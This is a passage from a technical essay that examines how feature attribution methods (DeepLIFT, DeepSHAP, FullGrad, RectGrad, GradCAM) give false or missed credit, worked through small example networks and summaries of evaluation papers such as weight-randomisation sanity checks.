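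½ [ReLU(z₀ + Δz⁺) − ReLU(z₀)] + ½ [ReLU(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − ReLU(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

This is the average of the group's effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second. Swapping Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ gives the negative group's share. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes the step in the same way, as computing exact Shapley values for two groups and then passing them down linearly, which requires more computation.

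In the outer unit of g, the positive group is 2 and the negative group is −1. The positive group raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its share is 1.5 and the negative group's is −0.5. These are the correct scores for g. RevealCancel gives f the same scores, so the false credit in f − g disappears.

The problem can return with three inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, point out that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general, even if the values for every layer are exact. For example, a network can compute the maximum of x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1, with a reference of zero, by comparing x₁ with x₂ first and then the larger with x₃, or by comparing x₂ with x₃ first.

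In the first network, the maximum of 3 and 2 is 3, and the Shapley values divide it into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In the second comparison, 3 against 1, the winner gets 2.5 and x₃ gets 0.5. The chain rule then divides the 2.5 in the ratio of 2 to 1. Every single step is exact, yet the result differs from the true Shapley values and from the result for the other order:

| Calculation | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 1 |
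| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Shapley values | 11/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ compared first | 5/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ compared first | 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If ReLUs compute the comparisons, as in max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), RevealCancel gives the same fractions. Subtracting the second network from the first gives a function that is always zero, but the three null inputs get attributions of −1/3, 1/12 and 1/4. RevealCancel corrects how a unit handles opposing contributions, but its attributions still depend on how the network arranges the calculation.

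RevealCancel also has a practical drawback. When a unit is off at both the reference and the actual input, RevealCancel may still give its inputs positive and negative scores, because the positive group alone would have switched the unit on. The Rescale rule passes nothing back through such a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the RevealCancel scores noise if the unit is a pattern detector that has not detected its pattern. For a network on DNA sequences, they prefer Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel after them.

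### From DeepLIFT to DeepSHAP

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) described DeepLIFT's scores as Shapley-type values for a linearised version of the network. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee turned this into a method called DeepSHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of the network, divides each value by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier, and combines the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule. The Shapley values are easy to compute exactly for linear layers, max-pooling and functions of one number. A ReLU has only one input, which gets credit for the whole change in output, so its multiplier is the same as under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

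Lundberg and Lee state two assumptions. The first is that the inputs are independent, so the values of the present inputs carry no information about the absent ones. The second is that the model is linear, which is necessary for replacing the average output over many possible values of the absent inputs with the output at their average value. Linearity also justifies the chain rule, which they label a linear approximation.

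Only the second assumption can cause false credit in f − g. The first only determines how to fill in absent inputs, and exact Shapley values computed this way still assign zero to a null input.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, remove half of the linearity assumption. Instead of comparing the input with one average reference, they compare it with each of many background samples and average the scores:

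φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) × Σ φᵢ(x, b), summed over all samples b in the background set D

For exact Shapley values, averaging the scores over the background samples is correct, because the value of a set of inputs is the output averaged over those samples, and the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. Using the average of the samples as a single reference can give a different answer. For |x| at x = 1, with background samples −1 and 1, the average reference is 0 and x gets a score of 1. The output at both samples is 1, the same as at x = 1, so x scores 0 against each sample and the averaged score is correctly 0.

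DeepSHAP still relies on the other use of linearity, because it computes the scores for each sample with the chain rule. Suppose the two background samples for f − g + x₃ have (x₁, x₂) equal to (0, 0) and (1.5, 0). The first sample gives x₁ and x₂ the false scores −0.5 and 0.5, as before. The second correctly gives them both zero, because no unit switches between (1.5, 0) and (3, 1). The averages are −0.25 and 0.25, which are closer to zero but still wrong.

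Errors from different background samples can partly cancel. With (0, 2) as the background, for instance, x₁ gets 1/12 and x₂ gets −1/12, the reverse of the signs for (0, 0). But more samples may not reduce the error further, because it comes from the rule and not from chance. Averaging can also create false credit. At the input (3, 0), a reference of (0, 0) gives both x₁ and x₂ a score of zero, in x₂'s case because DeepLIFT always gives zero to an input that equals its reference. Adding the sample (0, 2) changes their average scores to 0.1 for x₁ and −0.1 for x₂.

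Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed reference. The network g is a counterexample because it has only such layers, yet its DeepSHAP scores are (2, −1) and its Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5). The claim also fails for a network with one hidden layer that computes min(x₁, x₂), where DeepSHAP gives all the credit to the smaller input and the Shapley values split it. This second error is not false credit, though, because min(x₁, x₂) depends on both inputs.

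### What does the choice of background change?

Chen and colleagues compared a single black reference image with 1,000 random training images as references for a small-image classifier with 75.56% accuracy. Dark pixels are common in the images, but they received little credit with the black reference. This low credit follows from the formula, which always gives black pixels zero when the reference is black. Dark pixels received much more credit with the random images, which Chen and colleagues judge more sensible. Averaging over random images therefore lets black pixels receive credit, but the experiment doesn't show that the additional credit is correct, because nobody knew which dark pixels the classifier used.

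The background also determines which comparison the scores describe. Chen and colleagues explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, his sex received none, his age received less, and his physical activity received more. Both sets of scores can be correct. Sex is not a null input even though its score is zero in the second comparison, because changing it would still change the model's output.

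### How far are the scores from Shapley values?

Ancona and colleagues measured the gap on three networks in 2019. The first predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, few enough to compute exact Shapley values with 262,144 runs of the network for each of 100 test samples. The second classifies DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the third classifies handwritten digits of 784 pixels. For these two, they estimated the values by sampling until the estimates settled, which took 6 million runs and about four hours for 50 digit images.

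Ancona and colleagues then compared each method's scores with these Shapley values, measuring the size of the errors and how well the rankings agreed. DeepLIFT was fast but less accurate than their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which passes a mean and a variance through the network instead of single numbers to represent the effect of random sets of absent inputs. On the DNA sequences, the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that DeepLIFT's developers recommend was the most accurate of the methods that use a backward pass, and only DASP and the sampling methods came closer to the Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues call the backward methods "fast but coarse" approximators. They left out DeepSHAP because they consider it equivalent to the Rescale rule when the reference is fixed at zero.

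These measurements confirm that the approximation causes errors on trained networks, but they do not isolate false credit. The errors are averaged over all inputs, and most of the error may come from how credit is divided among inputs that matter. The digits are a particularly weak test for null inputs because their background is black and the reference is zero, so DeepLIFT and the Shapley value both give every background pixel exactly zero. DeepSHAP's poor result on the null patches of Khakzar and colleagues concerns false credit more directly, but for the reasons already given, it does not show that the chain rule is the cause.

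Ancona and colleagues also compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients in 2017. In most of their tests the two gave similar scores, especially on simple models. The scores diverged in recurrent networks whose units multiply two signals, where DeepLIFT can even lose completeness. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) outputs 2 at (3, 1). If the Rescale rule handles the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient handles the product, x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 2, so the scores add up to 4 instead of 2.

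### The case for using DeepLIFT anyway

The main argument for using DeepLIFT is speed, because it needs only one backward pass per reference. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP also support more types of layers than DASP. The same survey describes ShapNets, which are networks designed to make their Shapley values easier to estimate. However, ShapNets restrict the architecture, and in their simplest form they predict less accurately.

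DeepSHAP is good at finding the inputs with the largest effects. Chen and colleagues combined a convolutional network with a set of decision trees to recognise handwritten zeros, then hid the 10% of pixels with the highest positive or negative scores. Hiding the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP changed the prediction more in the expected direction than hiding those ranked highest by LIME or KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. DeepSHAP performed about as well as a sampling method with a fraction of the computation. But this test covers only the top of the ranking, so it can miss pixels with moderate false scores lower down. It can also miss a null pixel at the top, because hiding it along with several important pixels does not reduce the measured effect.

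One experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues includes inputs that should get little credit. They generated random DNA sequences, inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, and trained one network to detect GATA1 patterns, TAL1 patterns, and the presence of both. When explaining the GATA1 output, a method should give TAL1 patterns low scores. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave them positive scores, and Shrikumar and colleagues report no such failure for DeepLIFT. But the network was small, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and although TAL1 patterns were irrelevant to the GATA1 label, they did not know whether the network ignored them.

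The results for the presence of both patterns show the opposite error, missed credit. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, integrated gradients, and gradient times input all sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer corrected this, so the choice between the two DeepLIFT rules affects missed credit as well as false credit.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging models and finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest methods with stronger guarantees or directly interpretable models. They also extend DeepSHAP to chains of models owned by different companies, such as a bank that uses another firm's credit score. Each company passes attribution scores back to the next without revealing its model. They prove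 that completeness holds at every stage, but as f − g shows, the bank cannot tell from correct totals whether an individual attribution score belongs to an input that has no effect.

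## What do early-layer gradients and bias terms add?

Guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and DeepLIFT credit irrelevant inputs because they change how a signal passes back through a unit. The plain gradient makes no such change, but it also did badly on the null patches of Khakzar and colleagues, scoring 0.835. FullGrad, which combines unmodified gradients with bias terms from many layers, did worse, scoring 1.00. Two properties of ordinary networks may contribute to these results. Early-layer gradients react to details that cancel only in later layers, and biases add amounts to the output that don't belong to any particular pixel.

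### Why irrelevant regions rarely have zero gradients

A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network often receives input from only 3 × 3 pixels. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a unit that detects vertical edges responds to both the edge of a dog's ear and the edge of a door frame. Each additional 3 × 3 layer widens the input area by two pixels, and pooling widens it faster. Only units in much later layers receive input from a large enough area to distinguish the ear from the door frame, and their weights determine whether the door frame affects the "dog" logit.

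Suppose a region has four pixels, two units detect edges in it, and the next layer subtracts one edge from the other:

e₁ = ReLU(p₁ − p₂), e₂ = ReLU(p₃ − p₄), s = e₁ − e₂, y = q + s

Here q is the contribution of the rest of the image. If the pixels are (2, 1, 2, 1), both edge units output 1 and s is zero. Setting all four pixels to zero leaves y unchanged, so the region is a null patch. Gradient times input gives these scores at each depth:

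| Depth | Scores in the region | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 2, −1, −2, 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Edge units | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the two-pixel patch in the first section, the signed scores are correct and add up to zero, but taking absolute values stops them from cancelling. Here the unwanted total also grows in layers closer to the image.

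A trained network is unlikely to have zero gradients at the pixels of a null patch. The test for a null patch compares the output with and without the whole patch, which doesn't determine any of the individual partial derivatives. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 of them, and each is zero only if every path from that pixel to the output is inactive or the active paths cancel exactly.

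### Do networks filter out irrelevant features?

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argue that gradient maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. Units that respond to the background often have positive pre-activations, so they stay active and let the gradient through. Earlier explanations held instead that the scattered pixels really matter to the network, that the gradient changes sharply between neighbouring images, or that saturation hides the important features.

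One experiment replaced a 10 × 10 pixel corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise to show that a map can credit useless pixels. A convolutional network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals, but its gradient maps still had nonzero scores in the corner.

However, a pixel that doesn't help predict the label can still affect the network's output. In the quantitative version of this test, every image had the same noise in the corner. During training, this patch adds the same amount to a first-layer unit's sum in every image, as a bias does, so the network doesn't learn to ignore changes in the patch. The gradient measures the effect of such changes, so a nonzero value may describe the function correctly. Changing the noise after training and checking whether the logits change would settle this.

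Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment on 100 correctly classified images in which they had marked the object. They blanked out hidden-layer activations corresponding to either the object or the background, and measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest logit. Blanking out the object reduced the gap more than blanking out the background. They then looked at the hidden layers' activations and saw no clear difference in how often the network kept object and background features. But they left measuring this for later work, so their central claim that networks do not filter by relevance is based on visual inspection.

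Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient backwards through Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. They found that background regions had relatively small gradients in the late layers and large ones near the image, and they attribute this to repeated multiplication, which makes the noise grow exponentially. But the object's gradients go through the same multiplication, so it does not explain why the background's gradients grow faster. The example with two edges suggests that this happens partly because effects that cancel in a late layer are separate in earlier layers.

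### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues propose to stop the noise at every layer. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation a by the signal R that arrives from above. It passes R on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

T = R if aR > τ, otherwise 0

At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel value and drops negative results. Its threshold, τ, is set to a percentile of the products of activation and signal in each layer. Kim and colleagues prove that with τ = 0, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation times input with the negative scores removed. Many products are zero because the units are off, so settings between the 20th and 80th percentiles made little difference. Above the 80th, a map for a cabbage butterfly showed the insect and some flowers, and above the 95th, it showed mostly the spots on the wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th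 percentile for their comparisons.

A high threshold does not fix the flaw in guided backpropagation. In the earlier three-unit network y = a + b − c, with a = ReLU(x₁) and b = c = ReLU(x₂), the products at (1, 9) are 1 for a, 9 for b and −9 for c. With any threshold from 1 up to 9, only b passes its signal on, so the null input x₂ scores 9 and x₁ scores 0. At τ = 0, x₁ would have kept its score of 1. Kim and colleagues considered a rule that also passes large negative products, but rejected it because they count a unit as important only if it raises the logit. Here, that rule would have let b and c cancel, correctly giving x₂ a score of 0, but x₁ would still have scored 0.

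In the RectGrad paper's own tests, RectGrad and DeepLIFT gave the noisy corner the least credit, while the other methods gave it a substantial amount. DeepLIFT's result depends on the reference input, because a reference with the same noise in the corner would guarantee that the corner scores zero.

Kim and colleagues also replaced pixels with a constant and retrained the network. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, RectGrad reduced accuracy the most, but only slightly more than gradient times input did (an area under the accuracy curve of 0.5385 against 0.5408, where lower is better). When they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels, RectGrad's lead was larger (0.338 against 0.393 for DeepLIFT and 0.444 for a random order, where lower is again better). Retraining shows which pixels carry information about the label, but the original network may have used different ones.

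RectGrad's developers argue that, unlike guided backpropagation, it does not recover the input image, because its product of activation and signal violates an assumption in Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation does so. But RectGrad could still recover the image even if that proof does not apply to it. The developers also report that RectGrad maps usually changed when an imperceptible change to the image altered the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues nevertheless found that RectGrad's maps do not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

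The final multiplication also gives medium tones hardly any credit, because ImageNet pixel values are usually centred on zero and medium tones fall close to it. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this on pictures of great grey owls and recommends dropping the multiplication.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

Most comparisons use the gradient to explain the whole network but use GradCAM to explain only the layers after the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore introduced a comparison of methods at the same depth, which Rao and colleagues extended to seven networks in 2023. To explain a network from a middle layer, they treat the earlier layers as preprocessing, score the middle layer's activations, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

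Rao and colleagues tested attribution methods on the grids from their evaluation of composite LRP rules, in which all four photographs can influence the logit. A uniform map puts 0.25 of its positive credit on the correct photograph. The gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored close to that when computed at the input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as GradCAM at the last convolutional layer, but GradCAM did very badly when applied near the input.

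Much of GradCAM's advantage on the grids therefore comes from using a late layer, and the same may be true of its advantage on the null patches. But attribution is also easier at a late layer. Each unit there has already collected information from a large area, and the map shows where those units are, not which pixels influenced them.

Low scores at the input do not prove that a method credits irrelevant inputs either. One grid included photographs of two dogs of different breeds, and covering parts of the second dog changed the logit for the first dog's breed. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that in many apparent failures, the method may be highlighting features that the network uses.

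With three photographs disconnected from the logit, the plain gradient methods and guided backpropagation gave them no credit, as they must for inputs with no path to the logit. GradCAM failed even at the last layer. In these grids, the bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, and GradCAM credited both although only the top-left one could affect the logit. This happens because GradCAM averages each filter's gradient over all positions. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 at two positions and the logit uses only the first. The gradient is (1, 0), the average is 1/2, and GradCAM gives both positions 1/2. According to Sarpong and Commey, a variant called HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives the correct (1, 0).

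The null patches could easily fail to reveal this error. A null patch affects the output for a different class from the one being explained, so it probably activates different filters, whereas two photographs of the same class activate the same ones. A method that discards position can therefore give false credit even at late layers.

### Letting opposite scores cancel

If the noise near the input is mostly positive and negative scores that cancel over a region, adding neighbouring signed scores should remove it. Rao and colleagues tried this by blurring the attribution maps. On VGG19, blurred integrated gradients at the input located the right photograph better than GradCAM did at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' results from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

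The blurring result is the best evidence that cancellation matters, because blurring changes neither the network nor the backward pass. However, it supports claims only about large regions. The widest blur used a 257-pixel window on photographs 224 pixels wide, so the result could not show which part of an object mattered.

Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG19, but hardly at all on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales each filter's outputs using averages from the training data. Because this step centres the values around zero, the sign of an input becomes nearly random, and the step's biases then encode whether a contribution is positive or negative. They tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and more blurring brought no steady improvement there either. Adding up a region's scores gives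 its effect on the output only if the biases contribute little.

Early layers can contain useful information. *There and Back Again* (2020) found that, for several methods, averaging the maps from all layers located objects better than the best single layer did. This is evidence against a general rule that early layers only add noise, although locating objects is a different task from assigning zero to irrelevant pixels.

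### The part of the output that belongs to the biases

Gradient times input leaves out the biases. For ReLU(x + 2) at x = 1, the output is 3 and the gradient is 1, so the input's score is 1 and the remaining 2 comes from the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general formula for ReLU networks:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

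The second sum runs over all biases in the network. In a network without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles every sum and therefore the output, and a function with this property equals its gradient times its input. A bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so including these extra inputs extends the rule to networks with biases and gives the formula.

The bias part depends on the image, because the image determines which units are on and so which biases count. This means it can differ from the network's output for an empty image. For ReLU(x + 2), both are 2, but in the first section's small network, the output at (0, 0) is 0 while the bias part at (2, 1) is 1, because h₂ is off at the first point and on at the second. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only the bias part still classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100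 test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing. The bias part therefore carries information about the image, but it isn't divided among the pixels.

Zheng and colleagues ignore biases in their theory because the gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and RectGrad do not use them. This is harmless when measuring how sensitive the output is to the input, but it causes problems for methods meant to divide up the output itself.

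### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by changing how the image is encoded. They added a constant to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases so that every unit kept its value. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights and make the same predictions, so Kindermans and colleagues required the same saliency map from both.

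The network y = x₁ + x₂ outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). If we add (0, 2) to every input and a bias of −2 to the network, this input becomes (1, 2) and the output is still 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. But gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2).

Integrated gradients depend on the reference. If the original pixel values range from 0 to 1, a "black" reference, defined as a uniform image with the smallest value in the data, gives the following results:

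| Encoding | Input | Bias | Gradient | Zero reference | Black reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Add (2, 2) | (3, 2) | −4 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Add (0, 2) | (1, 2) | −2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

With a black reference, the scores stay the same after the uniform shift because the reference moves with the data. After the second shift, the smallest value is still 0, so the reference stays at (0, 0) and the scores change. A reference of (0, 2), shifted exactly as the data was, would again give (1, 0). DeepSHAP also passes if its background samples are training images in the new encoding, because every unit then has the same values as before.

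Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits with a network that was 98.3% accurate. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference failed even when the input encoding shifted from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Integrated gradients with a black reference passed under that shift but failed when the added constant was a checkered pattern. Deep Taylor decomposition failed with a zero reference, where it matches LRP, but passed with a reference calculated from the covariance of the data, because adding a constant does not change the covariance.

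In one demonstration, they drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input reproduce it for one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The prediction did not change, but the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either reference, so someone who controls the preprocessing can control the map.

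One can object that the shift changes the reference point against which the scores are measured. Zero in the new encoding of x₂ stands for −2 in the old one, and compared with −2, an x₂ of 0 does raise the output by 2. Normalising the data would also undo this particular manipulation, as Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge. The test is therefore evidence of a badly chosen reference more than of a faulty backward pass.

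The shift test also reveals little about how methods treat null inputs. These inputs have zero gradient, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give them zero credit in any encoding. Guided backpropagation credits null inputs but still passes the test, because a shift changes neither the weights nor which units are on. The practical danger is false credit for plain background, which is zero in one encoding and nonzero in another.

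### How FullGrad puts biases on the map

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to keep the bias part instead of discarding it. They argue that no single map can have both of two desirable properties. One is completeness, in the sense that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. The other is that the map stays the same wherever the network behaves as one linear function. Such a function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, and D scores cannot summarise D + 1 numbers. (Strictly, the argument also requires the scores to change continuously with those numbers.)

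Their solution scores biases as well as inputs. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to the inner bias or x. It needs no reference, but it gives no credit to the input that raised the output from 0 to 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the scores add up to the output itself, not to its difference from a reference.

In a convolutional layer, each filter adds the same bias b at every position. Multiplying b by the gradient at each position gives a map with the same layout as the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of this map, scales them to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarges the result. It does this for every filter in every convolutional layer and for gradient times input, then adds up all the maps. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so the sum includes thousands of bias maps but only one input map.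 Biases in the dense layers have no position, and FullGrad omits them.

A network with three pixels shows what can go wrong. Two filters, A and B, both compute ReLU(xᵢ + 2) at every position, and the output is y = A₁ + A₂ − B₂. The last two terms cancel, so y depends only on x₁. At (1, 1, 1), the output is 3:

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of filter A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
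| Bias of filter B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum with signs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FullGrad | 2 | 2 | 0 |

FullGrad gives the null input x₂ as much credit as x₁. The signed sum is correct, so taking absolute values causes this error. Scaling can make the error worse, because it lets a filter with almost no influence on the output count as much as the most influential one.

Keeping the signs does not always help. Suppose filter B has no bias and pixel values cannot be negative. Then A₂ − B₂ = (x₂ + 2) − x₂ = 2 for every image. The pixel x₂ has no effect, but the bias of A still contributes 2 at its position, so the signed map shows 2 there. The network does produce this amount, but it does so regardless of the image, so someone who reads the map as a description of image content will credit an irrelevant position.

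The two versions differ similarly on the shift test. ReLU(x) at x = 1 has a score of 1 and no bias. Adding 2 to the input and −2 to the bias makes the input contribute 3 and the bias −2. The signed contributions still sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 5 before scaling.

Biases can be large in real networks. Srinivas and Fleuret count the averages stored by batch normalisation as implicit biases and found that these were often much larger than the ordinary biases. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a variant called FullGrad+ that also adds a gradient-times-activation map for every layer. Each map already accounts for all of the output except what later biases contribute, so adding the maps together counts the same contribution several times.

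FullGrad did well in its first evaluations. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the output of a VGG-16 changed less than with the gradient, integrated gradients or GradCAM. This shows that FullGrad misses few important pixels, but a map that credits everything conspicuous could achieve the same. Removing signs lowered the score in a test that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels. FullGrad scored 8.3, a version with signs 12.9 and the plain gradient 11.9, with higher values being better. The standard deviations were around 20, so the ranking is uncertain. In another test on digits, which removed the lowest-scoring pixels, the version with absolute values did better.

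### Are early layers to blame for FullGrad's failure?

Khakzar and colleagues suspected that early-layer gradients caused FullGrad's result on the null patches, but they did not isolate the effect of those gradients. FullGrad also takes absolute values, rescales every map and includes biases, and any of these could produce the same score. GradCAM++ did worse at earlier layers, which fits their suggestion, but it combines gradients differently and uses no bias maps.

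Some of the same researchers had already proposed a competing explanation. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) blame the loss of negative signs when FullGrad and GradCAM++ combine gradients. They supported this with several variants that handle positive gradients differently. By this explanation, FullGrad could fail even if it used only late layers.

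To separate the causes, one could calculate FullGrad on the same null-patch images from each layer alone, then from all layers except the earliest ones. Each calculation would need versions with and without signs, with and without scaling, and with and without the bias maps. For the unscaled versions with signs, the result should be the patch's total in logit units rather than a ratio, which can become meaningless when its denominator is close to zero.

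If the early layers cause the null patch's credit, leaving them out should reduce it even when nothing else changes. If the absolute values cause it, restoring the signs should reduce it with all layers included. If the credit disappears only when the bias maps are removed, it comes from constants the network adds at that position.

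## What do tests with randomised weights show?

Nobody knows which pixels are null in a real classifier, so there is usually no correct map to compare a saliency map with. A weight randomisation test doesn't need one, because researchers replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the weight randomisation test. Binder and colleagues complain that people often treat it as the only criterion for keeping or discarding a method. The test can expose a method that ignores part of the network, but it doesn't check whether null inputs score zero.

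### Three ways to remove what a network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues used three procedures:

- In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the layer that computes the logits, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the image. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps, with a new map after each one.
- In independent randomisation, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time and kept all the others.
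- In label randomisation, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses several measures to compare the maps from before and after the weights were randomised. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and the paper reports it for both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. All the measures were close to zero when saliency maps were compared with pure noise.

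### Which maps changed?

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the upper layers became random. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a guided map by a GradCAM map. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. A photographed bird remained visible in the maps after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

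Label randomisation gave similar results. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided map of a handwritten digit changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it could have been mistaken for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also noticed the resemblance between guided maps and the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. But a map that shows edges isn't necessarily wrong. Consider a row of four pixels and the network

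y = ReLU(p₂ − p₁) + ReLU(p₃ − p₂) + ReLU(p₄ − p₃)

If the pixels are (0.2, 0.1, 1, 0.9), only the middle unit is on and the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0). The map is correct and shows the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derived the general result for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on, so it is constant in uniform regions and changes at edges, even with a random filter.

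Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascading test in 2020 and obtained different guided maps. They confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided maps therefore depend on the early layers, which agrees with the experiments in which Nie and colleagues loaded trained layers one at a time. Adebayo and colleagues had also shown that a trained network and a fully random network produced indistinguishable guided maps of a bone X-ray. That comparison randomised the early layers too, so the bug may have affected it.

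The finding about the later layers still held after the correction. In VGG-16, the guided map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer. Several other methods also failed, including the z⁺ rule, PatternAttribution, the deconvnet and RectGrad, none of which the 2018 study had reported as failures. Their maps had an SSIM close to 1 with the originals even after some convolutional layers were random. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z⁺ map, as rank-1 convergence allows, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted map and used the higher similarity. Of the tested methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed.

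They also ran a random-logit test, which leaves the weights unchanged. For 200 images, they computed one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods whose backward pass converges, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. This test is closer to practical use because it examines the trained network and checks something a user might want to know. As in Nie and colleagues' comparison of two logits, the near-identical maps are more informative than the dissimilar ones, which may differ only because of noise.

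In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) treated random weights as a fault that a developer might want to detect, such as one caused by a program accidentally resetting a layer. They repeated the cascading test on VGG-16 with more methods. Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a ready-made composite of LRP rules were all insensitive to the weights of the higher layers.

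Another test used pictures of clothing to compare maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained on handwritten digits. With the gradient, the SSIM was 0.70 but the rank correlation was only 0.001. With guided backpropagation, the values were 0.81 and 0.51. Guided backpropagation therefore ranked the pixels similarly for two networks that had learned different tasks. The gradient maps were also similar by SSIM, but their pixel rankings were unrelated, so whether the gradient passes this test depends on the measure used.

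### Why the image remains visible

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, which explains why their results differ so much between measures. Gupta and Arora (2019) point out in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that multiplying one image by two different random vectors gives products that look very similar.

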